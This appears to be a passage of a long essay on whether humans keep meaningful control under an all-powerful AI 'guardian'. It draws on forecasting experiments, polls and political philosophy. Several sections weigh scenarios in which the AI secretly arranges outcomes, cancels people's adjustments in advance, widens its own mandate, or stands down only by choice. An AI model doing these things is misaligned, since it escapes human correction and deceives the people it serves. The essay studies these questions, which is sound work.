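Utah's agreement with Nolla addresses part of Elish's worry. It makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the AI and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement also partly meets Green's demand, since the company has to report results to the state and can't reduce the doctors' role without meeting its targets. But if the doctors tend to approve whatever they see, a high agreement rate would give the kind of false reassurance that Green describes.

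### Knowing something the system doesn't

People sometimes improve on an algorithm, so Green's argument is not decisive. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, combinations did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger of the two (a pooled effect size of 0.46). One team used the same set-up to test people on spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

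Unless the machine is better at everything, a person who does worse on average can still know something important about a particular case. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overruled it. Compared with the rest, they seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and they were less prone to overreact to striking events. A court that recorded how each judge's reversals turned out could learn which judges to trust with the power to overrule, though it would need many cases per judge and a way to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

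Designers can also decide in advance which cases need a person. Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for one. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro's collection divided the work in advance like this. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

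Hurricane forecasting in the US is the hardest case to judge, because the forecasters are highly skilled and still have full control, but a machine now forecasts better than they do. The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. Its specialists see the output of many models, including one from Google DeepMind, and decide the official forecast.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares DeepMind's forecasts with the official ones up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted where storms would go more accurately at most time ranges, for the second year in a row, and its errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. Since the official forecasters could see DeepMind's output, this is another example of a human–AI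 combination doing worse than the AI alone.

Preferring the older models could have led a forecaster to misjudge where the next big storm would land. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first pointed Hurricane Isaias towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin, in early October.

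The forecasters have two main arguments for keeping the final say. The first is that they have information the model doesn't. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, as saying that an algorithm doesn't use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure. Specialists also know which models to distrust. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well, but it predicted their strength less accurately than a simple guess based on past storms. Anyone who had let that model decide because it predicted paths well would have badly underestimated the winds.

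Their second argument is that people need a forecast to be steady as well as accurate. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. The forecasters therefore knowingly give up some accuracy to change their predictions gradually. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its track jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

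Live data should become a weaker reason to depart from the model if developers feed those data to it. Keeping forecasts steady is a good reason to depart from the model, but it may not require a forecaster, since a simple formula could average the model's last few predictions. The center could test this by running such a formula beside its own forecasts for a season, then asking local officials which of the two they would rather have used to decide on evacuations.

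## Would these findings hold for life under a superintelligent guardian?

These findings would probably hold only in part. Having a small say in decisions would probably make some people readier to accept an open guardian. There is little evidence that it would keep them content for a lifetime, and almost none that it would make their lives feel meaningful. Most of the experiments lasted minutes, and participants could leave. Surveys about driverless cars and AI in government come closer to life under a guardian, though they concern far weaker systems.

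| In the experiments | Under a guardian | Likely effect on acceptance | Evidence for this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A lifetime | Raises it as people get used to the guardian | Weak |
| People can decline the algorithm | Nobody can leave | Unclear | Very weak |
| A small bonus | Survival | Lowers it, except perhaps in an emergency | Moderate, but none for emergencies |
| The algorithm is somewhat better | The guardian is vastly better | Raises it | Moderate, but only for smaller advantages |
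| People can learn of errors | People may be unable to recognise errors | Raises it at first, but may cause suspicion later | Moderate for the first effect, none for the second |
| One person's forecast | Decisions for everyone | Lowers it | Moderate, mostly from imagined cases |

### Getting used to a car without a driver

Driverless taxis show how people react when they trust their safety to a machine they can't steer. Waymo runs them in several American cities. According to a passenger's account published by the American radio station WDBO, riders can choose the music, but the driver's seat is off limits and a recorded voice asks them not to touch the steering wheel or pedals.

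Digital Trends describes a Waymo video of early rides in Phoenix, in which passengers marvel at the moving wheel and then, apparently a few trips later, look at their phones. A company's upbeat video is weak evidence, but surveys find that people who have ridden in these cars are much more comfortable with them. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report on a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a driverless car, and 72% of these riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) found a similar gap among 5,119 adults. 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of those who hadn't ridden in one.

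This gap doesn't prove that riding changed anyone's mind, because people who already felt comfortable were more likely to take a ride. If riding had no effect on comfort, Batur and Pendyala's figures would mean that about one in five comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with about one in 40 of the rest. That difference is easy to believe, since few people who dread driverless cars would choose to ride in one.

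Comparing places avoids part of this problem because it includes people who have never taken a ride. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas where Waymo operates said the safety of driverless technology worried them more than harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. Living among the cars may have reassured some women in those areas, but Waymo's cities differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

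Even if riding calms people, it doesn't seem to weaken their wish for control. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four people wanted to be able to take over the car if something went wrong. Riders were roughly three times as likely as everyone else to trust AI-powered transport, but about equally likely to want to be able to take over. People can apparently get used to having no control and still want some. Here they want effective control in an emergency, which is much more than a slight influence on the steering.

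A control that people can see but not use may make them uneasy. One interviewee told Michigan Public (2024) that a driverless car would seem less uncanny without a steering wheel and driver's seat. If that guess is right, a parliament with nothing left to decide might mainly remind people of the power they had lost.

Americans haven't become less worried about AI in general as they have used it more. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 52% were in 2026. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. The figure has hardly moved since, even though the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). AI became much more capable over the same years, so people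 may have found new reasons to worry as they got used to the old ones. The same could happen under a guardian that kept improving.

### A guardian nobody can leave

A nervous passenger in a driverless taxi can call an ordinary one next time, but people couldn't opt out of a guardian. Most forecasting experiments mainly measured the share of people who chose the algorithm. Under a guardian that share would always be 100%, so researchers would have to measure acceptance by asking people whether they supported the arrangement or wished it gone.

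When Dietvorst and colleagues gave people no choice of method, those who could adjust the forecasts were still more satisfied, but they had to use the method for only ten forecasts. The nursing-home residents who benefited from small choices were in a position more like life under a guardian, because they couldn't easily leave.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, in which 31% of employed people said their job required them to use AI. Half of all respondents were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it every day. Daily use is therefore poor evidence that people approve of AI. People might come to accept a guardian they couldn't escape, or they might resent it more because they couldn't escape it. These findings don't show which is more likely.

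### Higher stakes, better decisions and hidden errors

People tend to be warier of AI when more is at stake. The University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector* reports a survey in which a third of Danes would let an AI decide at once on their building permit application, but only a fifth would use one for a diagnosis. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. The laboratory experiment on important decisions also found more reluctance at higher stakes.

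In all these cases a human could decide instead, and nobody expected that to end in disaster. Someone who thought humanity would probably not survive without a guardian might accept one at once and still object to an algorithm that decided on parole. None of these studies asked people to choose between a guardian and probable extinction.

A guardian's much larger advantage over people should make them more willing to accept its decisions, since aversion to AI seems to disappear when the AI performs better than the human. But it would also make even small changes to those decisions more harmful. Small changes did little harm in the forecasting experiments because the model was often far off anyway. If the guardian were near-perfect, people would make almost every decision worse by adjusting it, except in matters of taste, where their own preference is the right answer. The guardian could keep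 the damage small by allowing only slight adjustments, but people who understood the reason for this limit could no longer hope to improve anything.

People might not be able to tell when a guardian was wrong. This would probably help the guardian at first, since students who never learned the right answers trusted an AI assistant with a terrible record as much as one with a perfect record. Over decades, it could also lead people to see errors where there were none. Suppose the guardian lets a dam burst because preventing it would have caused something worse. A family that lost its home would have only the guardian's word for this, and the full explanation might be too complicated for anyone to check. An open guardian could promise to admit its mistakes, but people would have to trust it to recognise them.

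### Deciding for everyone

A person who rejects a forecasting model affects only their own bonus, but a guardian's decisions would bind everyone. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three UK studies on how people would like to share out public decisions. People wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself, though they didn't want to exclude it. They thought it less suitable for ideologically charged decisions, and valued it more for its potential results than for representing people or following a fair process. *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) reports that people wanted all three human groups to take part,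 with different amounts of influence.

A guardian that gave people a nominal say would have nearly all the weight in decisions, the reverse of the division people preferred. In the forecasting experiments, however, most people who could adjust the model's forecasts by only 2 percentiles still chose to use it. Someone who would have placed a student 20 percentiles above the model's forecast then had a weight of only 10% in the result. People may have been more willing to defer there because a test score is a fact that a model can get right, while a policy also depends on what people value. If so, they might let a guardian decide how to stop an epidemic but not whether to keep the schools open while it does so.

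Polling also suggests resistance to AI rule. In June 2025, 60% of US adults said that AI should have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27% said it should have some, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues asked people in the UK to compare ways of using AI to process permit applications. People were more accepting when humans were more involved, when the system was more accurate and when applicants could appeal. A guardian could offer accuracy and a right of appeal, though it would presumably decide the appeals itself.

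Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business. This suggests people might react badly to a guardian, whose main job would be public safety. But the effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so surveys about imagined AI may exaggerate how strongly people would resist a real one.

### What people mean by more control

Many people say they want more control over AI, but pollsters seldom ask how much. In a June 2025 survey of US adults by Pew Research Center (2025), 61% chose "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life", up from 55% a year earlier. Only 17% were comfortable with the amount of control they had, and 21% weren't sure. But 73% were also willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

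The question doesn't define "more control." One person might want to switch off the AI summaries in a search engine, and another might want a vote on whether companies may build superintelligence. People also didn't have to give anything up for the extra control, so the answers don't show what they would sacrifice to get it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the research centre AP-NORC. Eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a priority, and the shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans. A guardian could hardly offer that kind of control, because a guardian that nobody can overpower isn't under human control, even if people have a nominal say.

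The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also found that a majority of Americans thought AI at the level of human experts should not be built until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, or should never be built. Because they were judging AI before anyone had shown it to be safe, their answers are a better guide to whether they would let somebody build a guardian than to how they would feel after it had protected them for 20 years.

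American voters also lean towards worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay from the Foundation for American Innovation.

### Acceptance, contentment and meaning

Most of the experiments measured only whether people would use an algorithm, which is closest to measuring whether they would accept a guardian. Someone could accept a guardian because they saw no better option and still be miserable under it, or enjoy life under it and still find that life rather pointless.

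People can find present-day AI useful without feeling happier. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of US adults said chatbots helped their productivity, but only 8% said they helped their happiness and 6% their relationships. Since about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users felt more productive and one in six felt happier.

Americans expect a similar split in society as a whole. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. Over the next ten years, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one, while for mental health and well-being, 17% expected a positive effect and 48% a negative one. Even among heavy users of AI, pessimists about well-being outnumbered optimists by about two to one.

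There is much less evidence about meaning. In Pew's 2025 survey, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and half thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. These are fears about the future, but they suggest that a guardian could give people a say and still take away much of what gives their lives purpose. A retired engineer who missed solving problems nobody else could might gain more from a guardian that left some problems unsolved than from one that gave her a vote.

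### Why a small say might be enough

People who think a nominal say would make an open guardian bearable could point out that most people already have little control over the decisions that affect them. A citizen of a large democracy has one vote among millions, and it almost never decides an election. Courts, central banks, foreign governments and large companies settle much of what affects her life. She puts up with this because life is tolerable, officials sometimes listen to her, and she has a recognised place in the process. A guardian could offer her all of that and make far better decisions.

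One could add that people in the forecasting experiments didn't seem to need much influence over the forecasts, and that students valued being heard even after a decision was final. Many driverless-car passengers are comfortable without any say in the driving.

On this view, polls showing opposition to AI rule measure fear of unproven systems and distrust of the people in charge of them. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither main US party to do a good job of handling AI. Nobody polled had lived through 30 years of peace under a guardian. Children born into that peace would not miss power they had never held, and they would compare the small say they had with having none.

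### Why a small say might not be enough

Opponents could reply that a weak vote is bearable in a democracy because power can change hands. A voter who loses this year may win in four years, and enough voters acting together can remove a government. Under a guardian, people could vote unanimously against one of its central decisions and still lose. Each person would have as little influence as a single voter has now, and joining together would no longer give them more.

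An open guardian would also make it obvious how little say people had. Participants in the forecasting experiments had no larger allowance for adjusting forecasts to compare theirs with, but people under an open guardian would know how much power it had and could read in any history book what voters used to decide. The guardian could avoid false consultation by announcing what people couldn't change, but this would draw attention to the limits on their say.

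People would also run into those limits when they cared most. A right to make small changes feels generous to people who want nothing more. Suppose a town votes to rebuild on the flood plain where its families have lived for 400 years. A hidden guardian might arrange for an engineer to find a fault in the plans, and the townspeople would blame bad luck. If an open guardian instead let them choose only among three sites on higher ground, they would know who had stopped them and that no future vote could reverse the decision.

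The opponents have the better argument about conflicts like this one, because the laboratory evidence for giving people a small say comes from tasks in which people and the algorithm had the same goal. But such conflicts might be rare. People would probably find it easier to live with a guardian that overruled one town in a century than with one that consulted them every week and overruled them every month.

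## When is retained control hollow?

Retained control is hollow when it lacks what makes control worth having, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Some think control matters because it keeps people out of anyone else's power. On that view, almost any say people have under a guardian that openly holds power over them is hollow, because the guardian could take it back. Others think control matters because it lets people steer some part of their own lives, so even a narrow say can be worth having. A button that does nothing is hollow on both views, even if pressing it comforts people.

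If a guardian were near-perfect, people would have little reason to want control for the sake of better results. Anyone who thinks control is still worth having must value it for another reason, such as freedom from a master or the wish to live by one's own efforts.

### A kind master

Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has revived the "republican" idea that being free means having no master. On his theory, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can interfere at will and nothing forces the agent to respect people's interests as they see them.

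Domination requires only the power to interfere, not its use. The standard example is a slave who can do as he likes, but only while his kind master allows it. The seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney wrote that even a servant of "the best and gentlest man in the world" is a slave. Pettit compares such a person to a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases but keeps the bridle on.

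Interference can also happen without domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, gives the example of someone who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat on the Metro. This upsets the other passenger's plans but does her no injustice. A tax is deliberate interference, but Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they have an equal share of control over those in power. In the chapter *Democratic control* (2013), he writes that their influence must be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". Roughly, each person must have some influence, it must not depend on anyone's goodwill, and it must work.

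Citizens must also be able to contest decisions that go against their interests or ideas. They needn't win every time, but they should have enough control to blame a defeat on bad luck rather than on a master's will. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A rich citizen and a poor one can do so if neither has arbitrary power over the other.

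Some of the rulers Pettit discusses in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) resemble a guardian. A benevolent despot may provide excellent laws, but the subjects enjoy them only while the despot feels benevolent. A virtuous dictator is more reliable, because virtue lasts even when kindness is inconvenient. Pettit objects that virtue can still fail through corruption or weakness of will, so the subjects still depend on the ruler's will. He admits that this objection wouldn't apply to rulers who couldn't lose their virtue, but calls that idea fantastical. He is thinking of human rulers. Whether an AI's good character could be permanent is an open technical question.

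A guardian would still be a master even if people agreed to have it. Pettit's example is the slave contract of ancient Rome, in which a foreigner might choose to give up his freedom to a master in return for being taken to live in the city. If everyone alive voted to build a guardian, they too would have a master, and their grandchildren would have one without having voted. A right to leave would help only if people could go somewhere where nobody dominated them, and they couldn't leave the guardian's world.

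### Friendly but still in charge

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence is possible and that it is friendly. He argues that friendliness affects what it does with its power but doesn't remove the power. Even if it let people do as they liked, they would still be under its power, as a dog with the run of the house is still under its owner's.

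Sparrow argues that people wouldn't be free under the AI even if it asked them what they want and then carried it out, as civil servants carry out the decisions of a parliament. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify their decisions in terms people accept, and people must be able to stop them if they don't. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that could outwit every attempt to limit its power, so they would survive only because it wished them to.

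Sparrow also thinks that people would fail the eyeball test. He expects them to try to please the AI, as pets do their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. He could be wrong about a guardian that had harmed nobody for a century, but his main argument doesn't depend on this prediction. The test is also less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that people can accurately judge who has power over them, and the joystick experiments showed how badly people can misjudge their own influence.

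A guardian built never to turn against people is a harder case for Sparrow. If it merely never wants to harm them, he says, it still could if it wanted to, so they remain at its mercy. He concedes that people could be free under a guardian incapable of wanting to harm them. But he doubts that something with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent, and that anyone could impose those limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

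The doubt about agency is weak. As Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. Doubt that anyone could build such a guardian is a good reason not to count on one, but it doesn't show that people living under one would be unfree.

The worry about fixed motives is more serious. If engineers build a guardian that can't act against human interests as the engineers understand them, it will keep enforcing their view even if their great-grandchildren see human interests differently. Pettit makes a similar point about an imagined robot ruler with no will of its own. Unless later generations can decide whether to keep it, he argues, they live under the will of whoever installed it. To be free, people therefore need a way to change or remove the guardian, even if it is built to behave well.

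Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, questions whether Pettit's theory, as it stands, applies to a superintelligence. If an official has too much power, republicans can propose a better institution. But the guardian's power comes from its superior ability, and no new institution would close that gap. Pettit's theory assumes that people are roughly as capable as those whose decisions they contest, so Rost thinks it must be extended to cover this case. That is a reason not to treat Sparrow's verdict as final, though Rost gives no reason to expect that extending the theory would lead to a verdict more favorable to the guardian.

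### Free enough

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but questions whether we should mind. Luck summarizes Sparrow's argument in three premises:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If that is so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want no friendly superintelligence to exist.

The same argument applies to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in any choice, and nobody could remove him from power or face him as an equal. If the argument is sound, we should want God not to exist. Anyone who rejects that conclusion, including an atheist who wishes there were a God, has to give up one of the premises.

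Luck suggests giving up the first, and imagines a future in which new technology has made people decadent and afraid of losing their luxuries. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that might rival them. An AI that can't act against their interests lets them destroy or dominate all other sentient life, while one that can stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is better, even though it dominates humanity, and that we should therefore want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. This means having as much freedom as possible while something can still stop us when that is right.

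Luck gives parents' power over their children as a more familiar case, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who defends it. She argues that removing all of that power would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more than the freedom they would gain.

The comparison with God isn't decisive. Believers in a perfectly good God needn't worry that his goodness will fail, because it is part of what they mean by God, but the builders of a guardian would have no such assurance. Some people might also accept the conclusion that an all-powerful ruler of the universe would be unwelcome however good he was.

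The story about the aliens proves less than Luck wants it to, because the humans in it are about to kill or dominate everybody else. A republican who cares about everyone's freedom could also prefer the AI that stops them. The story is a good argument for letting a guardian prevent atrocities, but not for giving it power over where people live or how many children they have. The comparison with parents is weaker, because children grow up and their parents' authority ends. Luck acknowledges that children differ from adults in important ways, and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

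Even if Luck is right, people's control under a guardian would still be hollow by Pettit's standard, because Luck offers a reason to tolerate domination without showing how to avoid it.

### The learner and the instructor

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a more encouraging standard in their work on moral responsibility. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) describes a driver who turns right in a car that works normally. She has what he calls guidance control because she guides the car to the right, and regulative control because she could also have guided it to the left.

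Now suppose she doesn't know that the steering is faulty and that the car would go right even if she tried to turn left. She wants to turn right, and does. She still has guidance control, because she steers exactly as before, but no regulative control, because the car couldn't have gone anywhere else.

In a footnote to *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), Fischer replaces the fault with a driving instructor. The car has dual controls, and the instructor would turn it right if the learner showed any sign of going another way. The learner turns right, so the instructor does nothing. In Fischer's terms, the learner controls the car but doesn't have control over it.

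People under a guardian that seldom intervened would often be in the learner's position. Suppose a town chooses to build a school instead of a chemical plant, and the guardian would have blocked the plant. The townspeople weighed the reasons, voted and built the school without interference, so the school is their own achievement. This is a good reason to think bounded control need not be hollow. People felt less in control when the virtual partner Bobby could have stepped in, but on Fischer's account they steered just as much whenever they stopped the circle themselves.

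Guidance control, however, requires that people be able to recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent way and act on at least some of them. The result must also depend on what they do when any backup, such as the instructor, doesn't intervene. A dead button fails this last condition because the result is the same whether or not anyone presses it. Fischer describes Sue, who hates the local farmers and believes she could end a drought with a rain dance, but deliberately doesn't dance. She may be to blame for not trying to end the drought, but she isn't to blame for the drought. Someone who refuses to press a dead button is in the same position.

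People's reasoning must also be their own, and Fischer says it isn't when someone secretly manipulates their minds. Tegmark's protector god comes close to this when it gives people ideas in their sleep. An open guardian that waits like an instructor could leave people's reasoning alone, so in this respect they might have more control under a guardian they know about than under a hidden one.

Fischer is explaining responsibility, though, not how much control is worth having. A learner who wanted to turn left would get little comfort from hearing that she had guidance control whenever she turned right. Similarly, the people of the town that wants to rebuild on its flood plain may have guidance control over everything the guardian permits and still have no say over the decision they care about most.

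### Earning a million dollars

In the essay *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why people might want to steer their own lives even if a superior mind would steer better. He wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as somebody did. But in his own life, he cares how he reaches a result as well as what it is. He also wants to really steer, not just believe he does, just as someone might want a lover with feelings and not a convincing puppet. Sham control wouldn't give someone like him what he wants, even if nobody ever found out.

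Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants someone to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. On one view, he made 99.975% of the money himself, but on another, his efforts made no difference, because if he were going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the whole million.

Another AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever he is going to do, and he then earns $999,750 on top. If *E* is what he earns, the two policies give him

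- with the top-up, the larger of *E* and $1,000,000
- with the fixed gift, $1,000,000 + *E*.

With the first AI's top-up policy, his final total is the same whether he earns nothing or $999,750. With the second AI's fixed gift, each dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer. The second AI gives him 4,000 times as much money but leaves him more control over his final total. Yudkowsky describes what the first AI does to him as being "optimized too hard" by someone else.

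Yudkowsky's reasoning seems to conflict with Fischer's. It implies that a person isn't steering if an AI has already chosen the outcome, yet Fischer says the learner steered even though the car was going to turn right whatever she did. They can both be right, because Fischer is asking about responsibility and Yudkowsky about control over the outcome. The learner deserves credit for turning well, even though she had no say in which street the car ended up on. Similarly, if a guardian secured every important outcome, people could be responsible for a great deal while being unable to change much.

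Yudkowsky's solution is for a guardian to set better, stable rules that people can understand, and then not interfere further. People learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly, rather than pleading for help to stay in the air. He says courts follow precedent for a similar reason, since predictable law lets people plan their own futures. One reader replied under the essay that useful rules might be too complicated for people to learn in this way.

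Even stable rules could weaken people's motivation if they provided too much help. Yudkowsky compares this to children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, some of whom never become strong because they don't need to do much. To avoid this, a guardian might have to let some businesses fail and some marriages break down that it could save.

### Four ways of keeping a say

The table applies these standards to four arrangements.

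| Arrangement | Can it change results people care about? | Do people steer? | Does it end domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead button | No | No | No |
| An adjustment of at most 2% | Sometimes, if the guardian doesn't cancel it out | Within the margin | No |
| Full authority over local matters | Yes, in local matters | Yes, in local matters | Not if the guardian can take it back |
| A power to dismiss the guardian | Yes, by removing the guardian | Only in deciding whether to use it | Yes, if it doesn't depend on the guardian's will and people can afford to use it |

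The value of a 2% adjustment depends on the decision. People who could redirect 2% of a $1 trillion public budget would control $20 billion, which might keep every village library open. But a 2% adjustment is no use to a town that wants to know whether it may build on the flood plain, because the answer is either yes or no.

A guardian could also cancel the adjustment in advance. Suppose it wants to spend $100 billion on hospitals and foresees that people will raise whatever it proposes by 2%. It can propose $98 billion, and they will bring the total to almost exactly $100 billion. They will have used a real power without changing the outcome, like the man whose earnings the AI topped up. For the adjustment to be real, the guardian must make its proposal without compensating for the change it foresees, and people would find it very hard to check that it had done so.

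Full authority over local matters is much better for steering. A village that runs its own school and plans its own streets has regulative control as well as guidance control, because it could have decided otherwise. For someone who cares mostly about local life, this control is effective rather than nominal.

Retained control could shrink over time. Rost considers a superintelligence with a limited mandate, such as watching for threats to human survival, while existing governments keep authority over everything else. Parliaments might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because the intervention had worked. Many problems also have no clear boundary. A town's dam, for example, affects everyone downstream. Rost suggests letting an independent body rule on such disputes,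 but that body would have to resist an AI that could show how much good it would do with wider powers.

A power to dismiss the guardian could end domination, but if people had no other say, they might still spend their lives following its plans. This power is also the hardest to make real, because nobody can overpower the guardian and dismissal works only if it stands down. As Rost points out, a formal right to override a superintelligence is not enough if people can't do so in practice. If the guardian stands down only because it chooses to, people still depend on its will. They would escape that dependence if its design made resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to build such a limit into a system that capable.

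Sparrow's objection to fixed motives is weaker here than it was against a guardian with a built-in idea of human interests. If builders fix only that a guardian must accept dismissal, people can get rid of it when it turns out to be wrong about what they need.

People would also have to be able to dismiss the guardian without serious hardship. Pettit notes that an employer keeps power over workers who would suffer serious hardship if they left. If dismissing the guardian would bring back the dangers it was preventing, people might never dare to do it, especially if they had forgotten how to manage without it. And if dismissal took a majority vote, a minority who hated the guardian would still have to live under it, so they would also need some way to contest its decisions.

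### When people know the limits

Honesty matters most for the dead button. On Pettit's theory, misrepresenting people's options is a form of interference, so a guardian that passed the button off as working would be using its power over people as well as withholding control from them. If everyone knew the button was dead, it could be a harmless ceremony, or a form of voice if people could press it to tell the guardian what they thought.

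People with only a little control can also use it better if they know its limits. A council that knows it can redirect only 2% of the budget can concentrate on saving its libraries instead of spending a year campaigning over something the guardian has already decided.

But knowing the limits can make it harder to tell whether people are guiding their own choices. Fischer uses John Locke's example of a man who decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, because the lock plays no part in his decision. Once he knows about the lock, it may become his reason for staying. Under an honest guardian, some people would choose a permitted option because they liked it, and others because they saw no point in wanting anything else. They might not always know which reason was theirs.

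### A say that the guardian can take back

Being open about the power to take back a concession doesn't make the concession a right. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, after the colonists complained. At the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which openly asserted its full authority to make laws for them. According to Pettit, this declaration particularly enraged them. Richard Price, a Welsh philosopher who supported the colonists' cause, argued that a community under a master's power is no freer than an individual under one, however kindly the master treats it.

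By this standard, a say that the guardian can revoke is only a gift, though it can still be a valuable one. Suppose a village governs itself for 60 years before the guardian takes over. The villagers have built their streets, run their school and made their own mistakes, and the takeover doesn't undo any of that. They really steered the village during those years, even by Yudkowsky's standard if the guardian wasn't arranging the results. But they had no protection against the guardian itself.

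Ordinary political rights can also be taken away. Parliaments can repeal them, armies can seize power, and a large enough group of neighbours could gang up on one person. But a general planning a coup needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and other people can strike, refuse orders or fight back, while the guardian needs nobody's help. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so this difference matters even if nobody is ever completely free of domination.

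A say that the guardian can revoke is more than a gift if something other than the guardian's goodwill makes it hard to revoke. A public promise wouldn't be enough, because only a guardian of good character would feel bound by it. Rost mentions that several superintelligences with different goals might keep one another in check. One might then stop another from taking people's powers away, though people would depend on the balance between them. If the guardian were designed so that it couldn't take the say back, the say would no longer be revocable.

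The remaining case is a guardian that could revoke people's say but never will, because its character is so stable. For Pettit and Sparrow, people's say is still a gift, because they have it only thanks to the guardian's character. One could reasonably reply that a gift nobody will ever take back is as good as a right, and villagers who mainly want to run their own village might not care about the difference. But the difference would matter a great deal if the builders had misjudged the guardian's character, because the villagers would then have no protection.
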